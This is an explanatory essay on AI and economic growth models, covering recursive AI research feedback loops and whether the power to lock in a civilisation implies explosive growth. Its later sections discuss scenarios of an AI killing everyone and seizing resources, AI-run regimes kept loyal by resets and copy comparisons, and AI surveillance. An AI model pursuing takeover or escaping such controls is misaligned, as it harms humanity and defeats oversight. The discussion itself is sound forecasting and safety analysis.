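Kremer's simplest model assumes that population adjusts at once to better technology. In a more realistic version, population adjusts slowly, so incomes rise when technology improves quickly. At high incomes, further gains lead people to have fewer children. Population growth then slows, which eventually weakens the process that had sped up technological progress.

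Demographers call the move to smaller families the demographic transition. Roodman draws on the economist Oded Galor's explanation that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Worldwide, women had an average of 5 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s.

In his post on Roodman's model, Davidson uses this change to reconcile the two facts. He argues that models with diminishing returns to research imply accelerating growth as long as more output leads to more people. That link broke in the richest countries in about 1880, so the models give no reason to expect growth to have risen since then.

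American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person hardly changed. A likely reason is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, in America and elsewhere.

AI might restore the loop by supplying the missing workers and inventors. Trammell and Korinek explain that labour remains the scarce input until machines are close enough substitutes for workers, so it usually pays best to develop technology that makes workers more productive. Growth therefore continues to depend on people even as machines accumulate.

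### The case for a slowdown by 2100

If AI doesn't restore the loop, the recent record is good reason to expect slower growth. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the main empirical case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measure research effort by dividing spending on research by the wages of highly skilled workers. American research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not risen. By their calculation, each unit of effort now adds about one forty-first as much to productivity growth as it did then.

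Research productivity also falls within individual technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This weakens the objection that research only looks less productive because companies spread it over more products.

Research effort cannot keep rising at that pace unless machines contribute. It rose 23-fold, or roughly 4% a year, while the American population grew less than threefold. Most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of people and income to research, and that share has a limit. The United Nations' 2024 projections also show world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

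The steady-state formula for ideas shows what follows. With λ = 1, long-run growth of technology equals the growth of research effort divided by 1−φ, which the Bloom study puts at 3.1. Effort growing 4% a year gives technology growth of 1.3%, and once investment has caught up, income per person grows about one and a half times as fast, or 1.9%. That is close to the actual record. The table starts from this rate and changes only the growth of research effort:

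| Growth of research effort from now on | Growth of income per person after 75 years | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% a year | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% a year | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| None | 0.5% | 0 |
| −0.5% a year | 0.4% | 0 |

If research effort stopped growing today, income growth would fall to about a quarter of its present rate by 2100 and take centuries more to approach zero.

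The last row leads to a worse ending. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones examines what happens if the population shrinks for good. Researchers keep finding ideas, but their numbers fall too quickly for the total to grow without limit. If technology now grows at a rate g and research effort shrinks at a rate η, the most it can ever improve is

final technology / present technology = (1 + (1−φ)·g/η)^(1/(1−φ))

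With the figures above, technology roughly doubles and then stops improving. Income per person levels off at about 2.9 times its present value, and GWP eventually falls because the population keeps shrinking.

Some of this may come later than the table implies. Many talented people in poorer countries have never had the chance to do research. Bringing them into research could make worldwide research effort grow faster than population for decades, but this can happen only once. Birth rates could also recover, though the recovery would have to last.

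### If machines can do research

The projection assumes that people do the research. If machines did only the research, a constant population would still eventually lead to stagnation, but the projection would no longer apply if machines also produced the goods.

Steeply diminishing returns to research would not necessarily prevent acceleration in that case. Roodman models an economy in which output increases every input except natural resources, which earn a tenth of income. Growth accelerates as long as the exponent for research returns is above −9. He estimates that exponent at about −3 by adapting the Bloom team's method to his model.

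The timing depends heavily on the exponent, though. Roodman's long record implies an exponent of about +0.2, or roughly constant returns to research spending. His formula converts an exponent of −3 to a B of only about 0.15. Growth would take about 55 years to rise from 3% to 30% a year if B were 0.55, and about 200 years if B were 0.15. Both figures assume that machines merely restore the old loop. If machines were cheap enough to multiply quickly from the start, growth would jump at once and the wait would be much shorter.

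### A record without automated research

Growth accelerated while higher output could increase the number of people having ideas, and it stopped accelerating some time after that link broke. This makes a feedback loop between output and ideas a credible explanation. But the link has broken only once, in one world economy, and much else changed in the same century, including schooling, trade and the organisation of research. The timing alone therefore cannot prove that birth rates were the cause.

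Past growth also cannot show whether machines will take the place of the missing people. A theory in which machines eventually do every task can imply exactly the same growth in every year so far as a theory in which some essential task always needs a person, so better estimates of ancient populations would not help to choose between them.

The old loop is also a poor guide to how fast a new one would run. World population never grew much faster than 2% a year, and machines could multiply many times faster. But each new generation of people could learn every job the economy of its day required. Machines that could do most jobs, but not all, would not restore the loop, however quickly their makers could copy them.

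## Whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns

If machines could do research, better technology would again mean more researchers, but that alone wouldn't make growth accelerate. Each discovery would make it possible to run more AI researchers, but the next discovery might be so much harder that even they would take longer to make it. Which effect is stronger matters for growth in the years and decades after machines take over research, long before the economy reaches physical limits on its size.

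### The threshold in a single field

Take AI software, and suppose that nobody builds any more chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort in the idea production function then rises in step with A, and

growth of A = q·A^(λ + φ − 1)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Growth accelerates if λ + φ is more than one and fades if it is less. Researchers often write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/(1−φ) is the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

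In the table below, the first doubling of software takes a year and λ is one:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Fifth doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 57 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 25 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |
| In the long run | Growth fades towards zero | Growth stays steady | Singularity after 9.2 years |

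After two years, the software is between 3.6 and 4.4 times as efficient in all three columns, so it would be hard to tell from early data which path the world was on.

The 2020 study of research productivity implies that r is only about one third for the American economy as a whole. At that value, each doubling of technology would take more than four times as long as the last, even if the number of researchers grew in proportion to technology. An explosion driven by research alone therefore needs fields where returns to research are much higher than average.

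### What research on software and chips has returned

Software and chips may be such fields. In a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate r for three feedback loops: AI writing better AI software, AI designing better chips, and AI and robots building more chips.

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
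|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | |
| Chip technology | about 4, perhaps less near physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The software estimate starts from past gains in efficiency. r was about 1.4 for training image-recognition programs, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming. Better software also lets AI do things it couldn't do before, which raises the estimate, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. A separate review that allows for this shortage suggests a range of 0.5 to 2. These figures don't show whether the true value is above or below 1, and a 50% chance that it is above 1 is a fair summary.

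For chip technology, the note starts with an r of about 5. This estimate falls to 3 if thinking makes up only 60% of the research inputs, doubles to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, and falls to 4 because good ideas run out. These adjustments are large and rest on rough guesses. But the starting figure fits the historical record. The number of researchers it takes to double a chip's transistors has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is about four doublings of effort. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, so r can stay well above one even when ideas get much harder to find.

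For chip production, the note uses the familiar argument from full automation. Doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, so r is at least one unless raw materials run short, and any improvement in the robots raises r.

These probabilities leave out regulation and other human resistance. The three loops also share some risks. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence helped little with research. In each loop, r would eventually fall below one as technology approached its limits, so any acceleration would be temporary.

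### Feedback between fields

The software and chip loops are stronger together because they share a workforce. The number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip power. If research effort rises by 10%, software improves by 10% times its r and chips by 10% times theirs, and both gains add to the next round's effort. Progress therefore accelerates if the sum of the r values exceeds one. Two fields with r values of 0.8 and 0.5 would each slow down alone but accelerate together.

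Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, extend this reasoning to a whole network of research sectors. Progress and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, which creates a technological loop. An economic loop adds to it, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as

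ρ(M) > 1

M is a table of percentages. Each entry gives the rise in one sector's yearly progress when the technology of another sector, or of the same one, is 1% better. The symbol ρ stands for the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much the whole network amplifies an improvement. For the two fields with r of 0.8 and 0.5, and with λ again equal to one, the table is:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
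|---|---|---|
| Change in yearly progress in software | +0.75% | +1% |
| Change in yearly progress in chips | +1% | 0 |

Here ρ is about 1.44. If software is 1% better and chips are 0.69% better, yearly progress rises by 1.44% in software and 1% in chips. In both fields, the percentage increase in yearly progress is about 1.44 times the percentage improvement in the technology, so the percentage growth rates go up.

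Including the economic loop makes the condition longer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on data and computing power grows in proportion to output, which gives, with their symbols simplified,

u·c/(1−φ) + y·(t + d) + y·c·(e + k)/(1−φ) > 1

| Symbol | A 1% increase in | changes, by this percentage, |
|---|---|---|
| c | efficiency of algorithms | AI capability |
| u | AI capability | yearly progress in algorithms |
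| φ | efficiency of algorithms | yearly progress in algorithms, directly |
| y | AI capability | economic output |
| t, d | computing power for training; data | AI capability |
| e, k | computing power for experiments; for running AI researchers | yearly progress in algorithms |

The sum measures how much further capability a 1% gain in capability produces. The first term is the technological loop. In the second, AI raises output, which buys more training and data. In the third, the extra output buys more computing power for research. These economic effects can determine whether progress fades or accelerates. If φ = 0, c = 1, u = 0.6, and t + d and e + k are both 0.5, the sum is 0.6 + y. Progress then fades if 1% more capability raises output by 0.3%, and accelerates if it raises output by 0.5%.

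Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in the other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. It assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when that will arrive.

Automating even a small share of research can matter in a field with high returns. If automating 5% of chip research gives AI 5% of the influence over its results, and r for chips is 4, then the chip sector adds 0.2 to the sum. Software would then need an r of only 0.8 instead of one, and the available estimates for software range from below 0.8 to above one. This illustration assumes an elasticity of one between human and machine tasks in research. If the elasticity were below one, AI's influence would shrink as its work became abundant.

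### When some research stays human

In Charles Jones's example of such a weak link, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks like this do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

A formula shows why the speed of automation matters so much. Suppose machines do their research tasks in unlimited quantity, and all H human researchers move to the share h of tasks that machines can't yet do. With an elasticity σ between tasks, research effort cannot exceed

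ceiling = H·h^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, automating half of the tasks raises the ceiling 2.7-fold, automating 90% raises it 27-fold, and automating 99% raises it about 720-fold. People remain a bottleneck in all three cases, but each person supports far more research.

How fast research effort can grow depends on how quickly h, people's share of tasks, falls. Jones and Tonetti's figures for American industry since 1950 imply that this share shrank by about 1.7% a year. According to the formula, that rate lets research effort grow by at most 2.5% a year. If the share shrank by 20% a year, research effort could grow by up to 38% a year. Even that would be steady exponential growth, so a true singularity would require automation to keep speeding up or to take over the last task people do.

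| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new ideas | One stock of ideas for the whole economy | A network of research sectors that help one another |
| Extent of automation | Companies automate each task once machines can do it more cheaply | Full in software research and 5% elsewhere, taken as given |
| Evidence behind the numbers | American productivity and income since 1950, with ChatGPT's estimates of past automation | Trends in AI progress |
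| Effect of weak links | Growth stays slow for decades if past trends continue | None on the main result if automation is fast enough |
| Result | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075, or infinite income shortly before 2060 if all machines improve as fast as computers | Singularity within six years |

The two papers differ more on the speed of automation than on the mechanism. One bases its estimate of the speed on seventy years of machines of every kind, and the other on recent AI. The first estimate is preferable if AI will spread through research labs as earlier equipment did.

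The answer may differ from field to field. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) says AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field, measured by cost, ten times as productively as people. At σ = 0.5, research speeds up 1.8-fold. Infinitely productive AI would raise this only to twofold, but AI that did 90% of the tasks at the original tenfold productivity would speed research up 5.3-fold. Jones calls the benefit of making AI smarter the "marginal returns to intelligence", and in this example they are small until AI can do more kinds of task. He applies the framework to fields including software design and cancer treatment. A strong feedback loop is more likely in software, because a program can often be tested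 in minutes, while a cancer drug has to go through trials in patients.

The standard idea production function may be misleading when the number of researchers jumps. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell points out that it sets no limit on how fast a sudden crowd of researchers can make progress. He thinks this can't be right, because any number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. But much of the waste in large teams comes from the difficulty of sharing knowledge between people. A few very large AI minds might avoid this waste, in which case the function's predictions would be too pessimistic. Trammell still considers the function useful for forecasts that don't stray too far from past experience.

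Competition may also change what research produces. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that choose between safe, incremental ideas and risky, radical ones. At first, automating research tasks can encourage radical ideas, because AI helps researchers connect distant fields. Beyond a certain level of automation, rivals replace each invention so quickly that radical ideas are no longer worth the risk, and companies turn to small improvements. Total progress may still speed up because inventions come more often, but it can also slow down. They cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%, so the increase in papers is weak evidence of an equal increase in progress.

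### Data that accumulate as machines work

The number of AI researchers might grow quickly while they still lack the examples from which AI learns a task. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models growth under this constraint and includes no scientists. Machines learn each task from data that the economy generates as a by-product. More data make the machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take over new ones.

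If the stock of machines is fixed, this process eventually becomes very slow. People's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time, so if it halved between the tenth and twentieth years, the next halving would take twenty years and the one after that forty. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would still be cheaper.

If the economy can use its output to build more machines, however, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out fast. The data never wear out, so each year's production permanently improves the machines and widens the range of tasks they can do. Wages stagnate in the long run even as output explodes.

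Weak links work differently here than in Jones and Tonetti's model. When tasks need one another, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, which generates the missing data needed to automate them. When tasks are easy to substitute, production can instead concentrate on a few tasks where data are already plentiful, and automation may never reach the others. It does reach them if what machines learn at one task helps with the next, through a chain that connects the whole economy.

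The model assumes that machines can learn any task with enough data, so it has no permanently human tasks and leaves out any lasting preference for human work. The theorem guarantees only that the explosion happens at a finite date, which could be centuries away. It shows that diminishing returns to data don't by themselves prevent an explosion, but it doesn't predict one in the coming decades.

### How strong the loop is now

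Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop as it stood in 2026. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. For that, the product of three quantities has to exceed one:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms)

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, and it has roughly tripled each year. They assume research effort has tripled each year too, which makes the return to research about one. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or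 about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same calculation gives 2% to 4% per point.

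The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed to sustain the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
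| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself if the tenfold estimate, published in 2026, and the staff's own estimate of their productivity are both correct. It would not be if either of the more cautious figures is correct. The evidence therefore favors the conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but only weakly. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

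An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If the last five points had raised productivity from twofold to fourfold, the gain would now be about 15% a point, which is the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

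Most of the evidence for rising returns comes from the companies that sell AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit entire files. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its comparison of research decisions, a model from April 2026 did better than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

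OpenAI's spending on coding agents shows the same trend. The median researcher used almost nothing a day in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These self-reported figures show that AI has become part of daily research, but they are much weaker evidence that the loop is strong. Lines of code and spending on agents are inputs, and companies could be spending more on agents because they expect benefits later. If algorithms haven't improved much faster as a result, a hundredfold rise in an input might mean that returns are lower than the calibration assumes. Only a fast rise in algorithmic efficiency itself would show that the loop is strong, and outsiders have little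 of the data they would need to measure it, because they know little about the computing power used to train models since 2024.

METR has run one outside test, based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The technology news site The Decoder describes it in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models work on the already highly optimised program, with up to $10,000 each. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest by then. The test covers one small, heavily explored problem, so it may understate what AI can do in a laboratory with less explored problems. But unlike most of the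 companies' figures, it measures research results.

### How an acceleration could stall

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider training that needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If both use the same amount of computing power at the start, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing power needed. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop once efficiency had doubled, unless AI learned to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

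Better algorithms may need more chips too. Recent evidence suggests that many past improvements paid off mainly in large training runs. In an extreme version that the paper uses as an illustration,

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and further discoveries add nothing. The software loop would then have to wait for the chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading, in which researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making larger runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other kinds and find them.

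### Faster AI progress and faster growth in GWP

AI could improve at an accelerating rate while the world economy grew much as before. The software loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. They expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Progress on tasks that are hard to check, or for which little data exist, could lag far behind.

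So far AI has had little measured effect on output. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three. That increase would be compatible with very rapid progress in AI, but it is far below growth of 30% a year.

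The three loops in Forethought's estimates differ in how closely they are tied to GWP. The software loop could run inside a few data centres. Better chip designs affect production only once factories make the chips. The chip-production loop requires robots that can build factories and the machines inside them, and an economy with such robots could also automate much other physical work. An acceleration of that loop would nearly amount to explosive growth in GWP, so the 80% estimate for it is largely a restatement of the case for explosive growth from full automation.

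Money can drive AI progress for a while without much growth in GWP. The economic loop also works inside a single company, where better models bring in revenue or investment that the company spends on chips. Revenues at AI companies have grown about threefold a year. But spending that started at 1% of GWP and tripled every year would exceed GWP within five years. Well before then, either AI would have to make the rest of the economy grow much faster, or spending growth would have to slow. Local opposition could slow spending growth sooner. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

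## Whether the power to lock in a civilisation implies explosive growth

AI could also settle who rules the world, or whether anyone survives. Patel argues that this kind of power goes together with fast growth. When he introduced the simmer scenario, in which growth stays at 0.2% to 0.5% a year for 25,000 years, he considered the objection that a vastly superhuman AI might kill everyone and then spend thousands of years turning the galaxy into paperclips. He replied that an AI capable of this could also raise growth a great deal, so the world would be on the explosive path instead. If he is right, anyone who expects AI to bring about lock-in should expect explosive growth too. AI could seize control or set off explosive growth within decades, but a simmer or a locked-in state would last for millennia.

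### From power to growth

Patel makes the argument in one sentence. Written out in full, it runs:

1. An AI that can kill everyone, or permanently redirect civilisation, is far more capable than people.
2. Anything so much more capable than people could greatly raise growth.
3. If AI could greatly raise growth, growth would explode.
4. Therefore, if AI locks in the future, growth explodes and does not simmer.

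His conclusion doesn't follow without a step from "could" to "would", which he leaves out. "Greatly" is also too vague. If growth stood at 0.5% a year and AI raised it tenfold, it would reach 5%, which is too fast for a simmer but far below the 30% that counts as explosive. The argument covers only AI that takes control itself, but a government could use AI to keep itself in power, perhaps with much less capable systems.

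### A takeover followed by expansion

Patel's case is most convincing if the AI kills everyone and must then manage alone. It would have to run the power stations, mines and chip factories, or it would stop working as its hardware wore out. An AI that could do all this would have fully automated everything it needs, so its output could grow in step with its capital, as in the equation Y = A·K. It could also reinvest far more than people do, because nobody would need food, houses or holidays. The slowest economy in the earlier illustration of full automation, with capital worth two and a half years of output, grows 3% a year when people save 20% of output. It would grow 31% a year if an AI saved 90%.

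Other limits on growth would disappear as well. No regulator or voter could object, and a preference for human teachers and priests couldn't slow growth once there were no pupils or believers. Many different goals would give the AI a reason to expand, since more energy and matter would help it make paperclips, defend itself or claim other stars before a rival did.

GWP might not rise in such a world, because an economy with one owner and no customers has no prices at which to value its output. But growth would look explosive in physical terms, such as energy use. Patel's argument holds for an AI that survives its takeover and wants more resources.

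### Wrecking an economy takes less than growing one

An AI could wreck an economy without being able to run one. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. Growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of essential tasks, but disrupting just one of those tasks can do great harm. In his example, someone uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

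The equation for weak links shows how large the difference can be. Suppose, as an illustration, that an economy has 100 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5:

| Change | Total output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 90 tasks become infinitely productive | 10 |
| 50 tasks become infinitely productive | 2 |
| One task becomes infinitely productive | 1.01 |
| One task falls to a tenth of its normal output | 0.92 |
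| One task falls to a hundredth | 0.50 |
| One task stops | 0 |

Real economies withstand disruption better, because companies keep stocks, make repairs and find substitutes. An attack also has to do permanent damage to lock anything in, and most attacks on a bank or a power grid would not.

A disease might fix a civilisation's future without explosive growth. In slides from February 2026, Jones imagines a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. Designing it would take great skill in biology, but the virus would then copy itself, so its maker would not need factories, robots or any talent for business. If it killed everyone and no machines could carry on without people, output would fall to zero, and this collapse would fix the future. Patel infers the power to raise growth from the power to kill everyone, but that inference fails in this case.

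Computer security has a similar imbalance. An opinion piece on interest.co.nz points out that a hacker needs only one flaw, while defenders using Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, probably can't find every bug in every system.

Charles Jones thinks fast growth and catastrophe are linked. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) weighs faster innovation against the risk that the same advances lead to human extinction. An article from Stanford's business school quotes him as saying that a world in which AI raises growth a lot may also be one in which the existential risks are real. It describes a simple model in which AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 50-fold increase. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to one in three over forty years. If the increase takes the same forty years, growth is only about 10% a year, so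 even this trade-off doesn't involve growth above 30%. The model also assumes that growth and risk come together, so it isn't evidence that they do.

### How AI could keep a regime in place

Lock-in by a lasting regime is harder to achieve than extinction. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They say much less about how likely such lock-in is than about whether it is feasible.

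Earlier rulers failed at this for reasons that AI might remove. Foreign armies invaded, as when Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after twelve years. Soldiers and officials changed sides. Leaders died, and their successors wanted something else. (It is unclear how much that matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without ageing.)

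A regime would first need to preserve its values exactly. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, a regime could store a whole mind that understands its aims and restart it whenever a difficult case came up. Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1% chance of damage between two checks. If the system keeps three copies and uses the version that most of them share, the risk of error falls to about 0.03%, and with seven copies to about 0.00003%. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would have to keep them in many different places.

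It is harder to keep the AI loyal. An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could:

- reset its AI systems often to a state it had already tested
- have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more
- restart several copies of the original mind for important decisions, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their answers
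- ban any subject that led the copies to disagree.

The regime would also have to defend itself. If machines did every essential job, a strike or a mutiny could not bring it down. Natural disasters would be a small threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of one destroying civilisation is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, at least one such disaster would probably occur within a million years. But the worst natural disasters kill mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

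Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that several things could still destabilise such a regime. They cannot identify every way an AI's values might drift. They also worry about hacking, because a flaw could do worldwide damage where power is very centralised. An alien civilisation might be stronger than the regime, though they expect first contact to be billions of years away. Usable energy will also eventually run out. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

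The argument about storage is much stronger than the argument about loyalty. Engineers know how to copy data without errors, but nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen set of values. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a regime would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, since human-level AI would be enough and a ruler without rivals could run slow and expensive checks. If nobody solves even that version, they expect uncontrolled AI to end up in charge, which might cause a different kind of lock-in.

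Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks competition between societies is the source of instability that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad. He suggests this threat might end if the first country to automate research gained a lead of several centuries within months, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if space settlements turned out to be easier to defend than to attack. He says he is far from confident in this part of his thinking.

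### Rulers who prefer stasis

AGI, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, amounts to full automation at a cost no higher than human wages, so a regime that had it could probably grow its economy very fast if it wanted to. This supports Patel's claim that the power to lock in a civilisation brings the power to raise growth, but it doesn't show that the regime would choose to raise growth.

Some regimes that could grow explosively would have good reasons not to. New discoveries might raise questions that the founders' values did not settle, or give rebels a weapon. The regime might rely on an older type of AI whose loyalty it trusted, in which case better AI would be a danger. A ruler who feared these dangers could ban new technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so while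 completely stagnant. It would mainly give up the chance to leave Earth before the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable, in a billion years or more.

The post on Conversable Economist counts organisational and political change among the weak links that can limit growth. A government that refuses to change anything can therefore keep growth slow, no matter how capable its machines are.

The prospect of an explosion might itself lead to this kind of lock-in, which would then prevent the explosion. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that human leaders would live through great turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to keep their positions until they died of old age might restructure society to slow everything down. Once they had set up the necessary surveillance and enforcement, making the arrangement last much longer might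 take little extra effort.

A regime can safely stop growing only if nobody else is growing, though. In the earlier example of a single permissive region, a small explosive economy caught up with the rest of the world in about twenty years. So a regime that preferred stasis would first have to dominate the world. It might do so by outgrowing everyone else, in which case explosive growth would come before stasis, much as Patel expects. Or the major powers might set up the regime together, which would not require a burst of growth. Finnveden and colleagues consider this feasible if a large majority of those powers agreed. But no treaty has ever bound the great powers so tightly, and each would have a strong incentive to cheat, so dominance through growth looks like the easier route.

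### Control before full automation

A regime might not need AGI for lasting control. Finnveden and colleagues think AI that is well below human level in some areas could be enough. The tasks that AI does poorly might then keep economic growth slow while the regime used AI to monitor the population. Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, says lock-in could also emerge under slow growth. He doesn't describe how, but a surveillance state is one possibility.

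The cost of surveillance is easy to estimate. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together could do about as much computing as a human brain, or more. To watch one person around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year, roughly seven times average world output per person. The cost falls as computing gets cheaper:

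| Fall in the price of computing per decade | Yearly cost per person after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | $14,600 | $2,400 | $410 |
| 16-fold | $5,500 | $340 | $21 |
| 300-fold | $290 | $1 | less than a cent |

The first and last rows show the ends of the historical range that Finnveden and colleagues cite, and the middle row corresponds to a halving every two and a half years. Even at the slowest rate, a government could watch everyone within thirty years for about 3% of today's output per person. It would not need explosive growth to pay for this, since computing became much cheaper over the past fifty years while growth stayed about the same. It might not need to watch everyone either. Finnveden and colleagues suggest it could be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed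 parts of space.

But a government that can see everything still needs someone to enforce its orders. Human police and soldiers can refuse, and power station workers can strike. Robots that could replace the police and the army could probably also do much of the physical work in factories and on building sites. So the most secure regimes would be close to full automation, which is also the condition for explosive growth. This is a better reason to connect lock-in with growth than the one Patel gives, because it applies to governments as well as to hostile AI.

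However, the power to lock in a civilisation does not necessarily imply explosive growth. In the simulation by Jones and Tonetti in which 3% of tasks always need people, growth in income per person eventually falls to about 0.5% a year. A regime with loyal robot soldiers could force people to keep doing those few tasks, and so have all the control it needed even though the economy hardly grew.

### Fifty inventions and the same rulers

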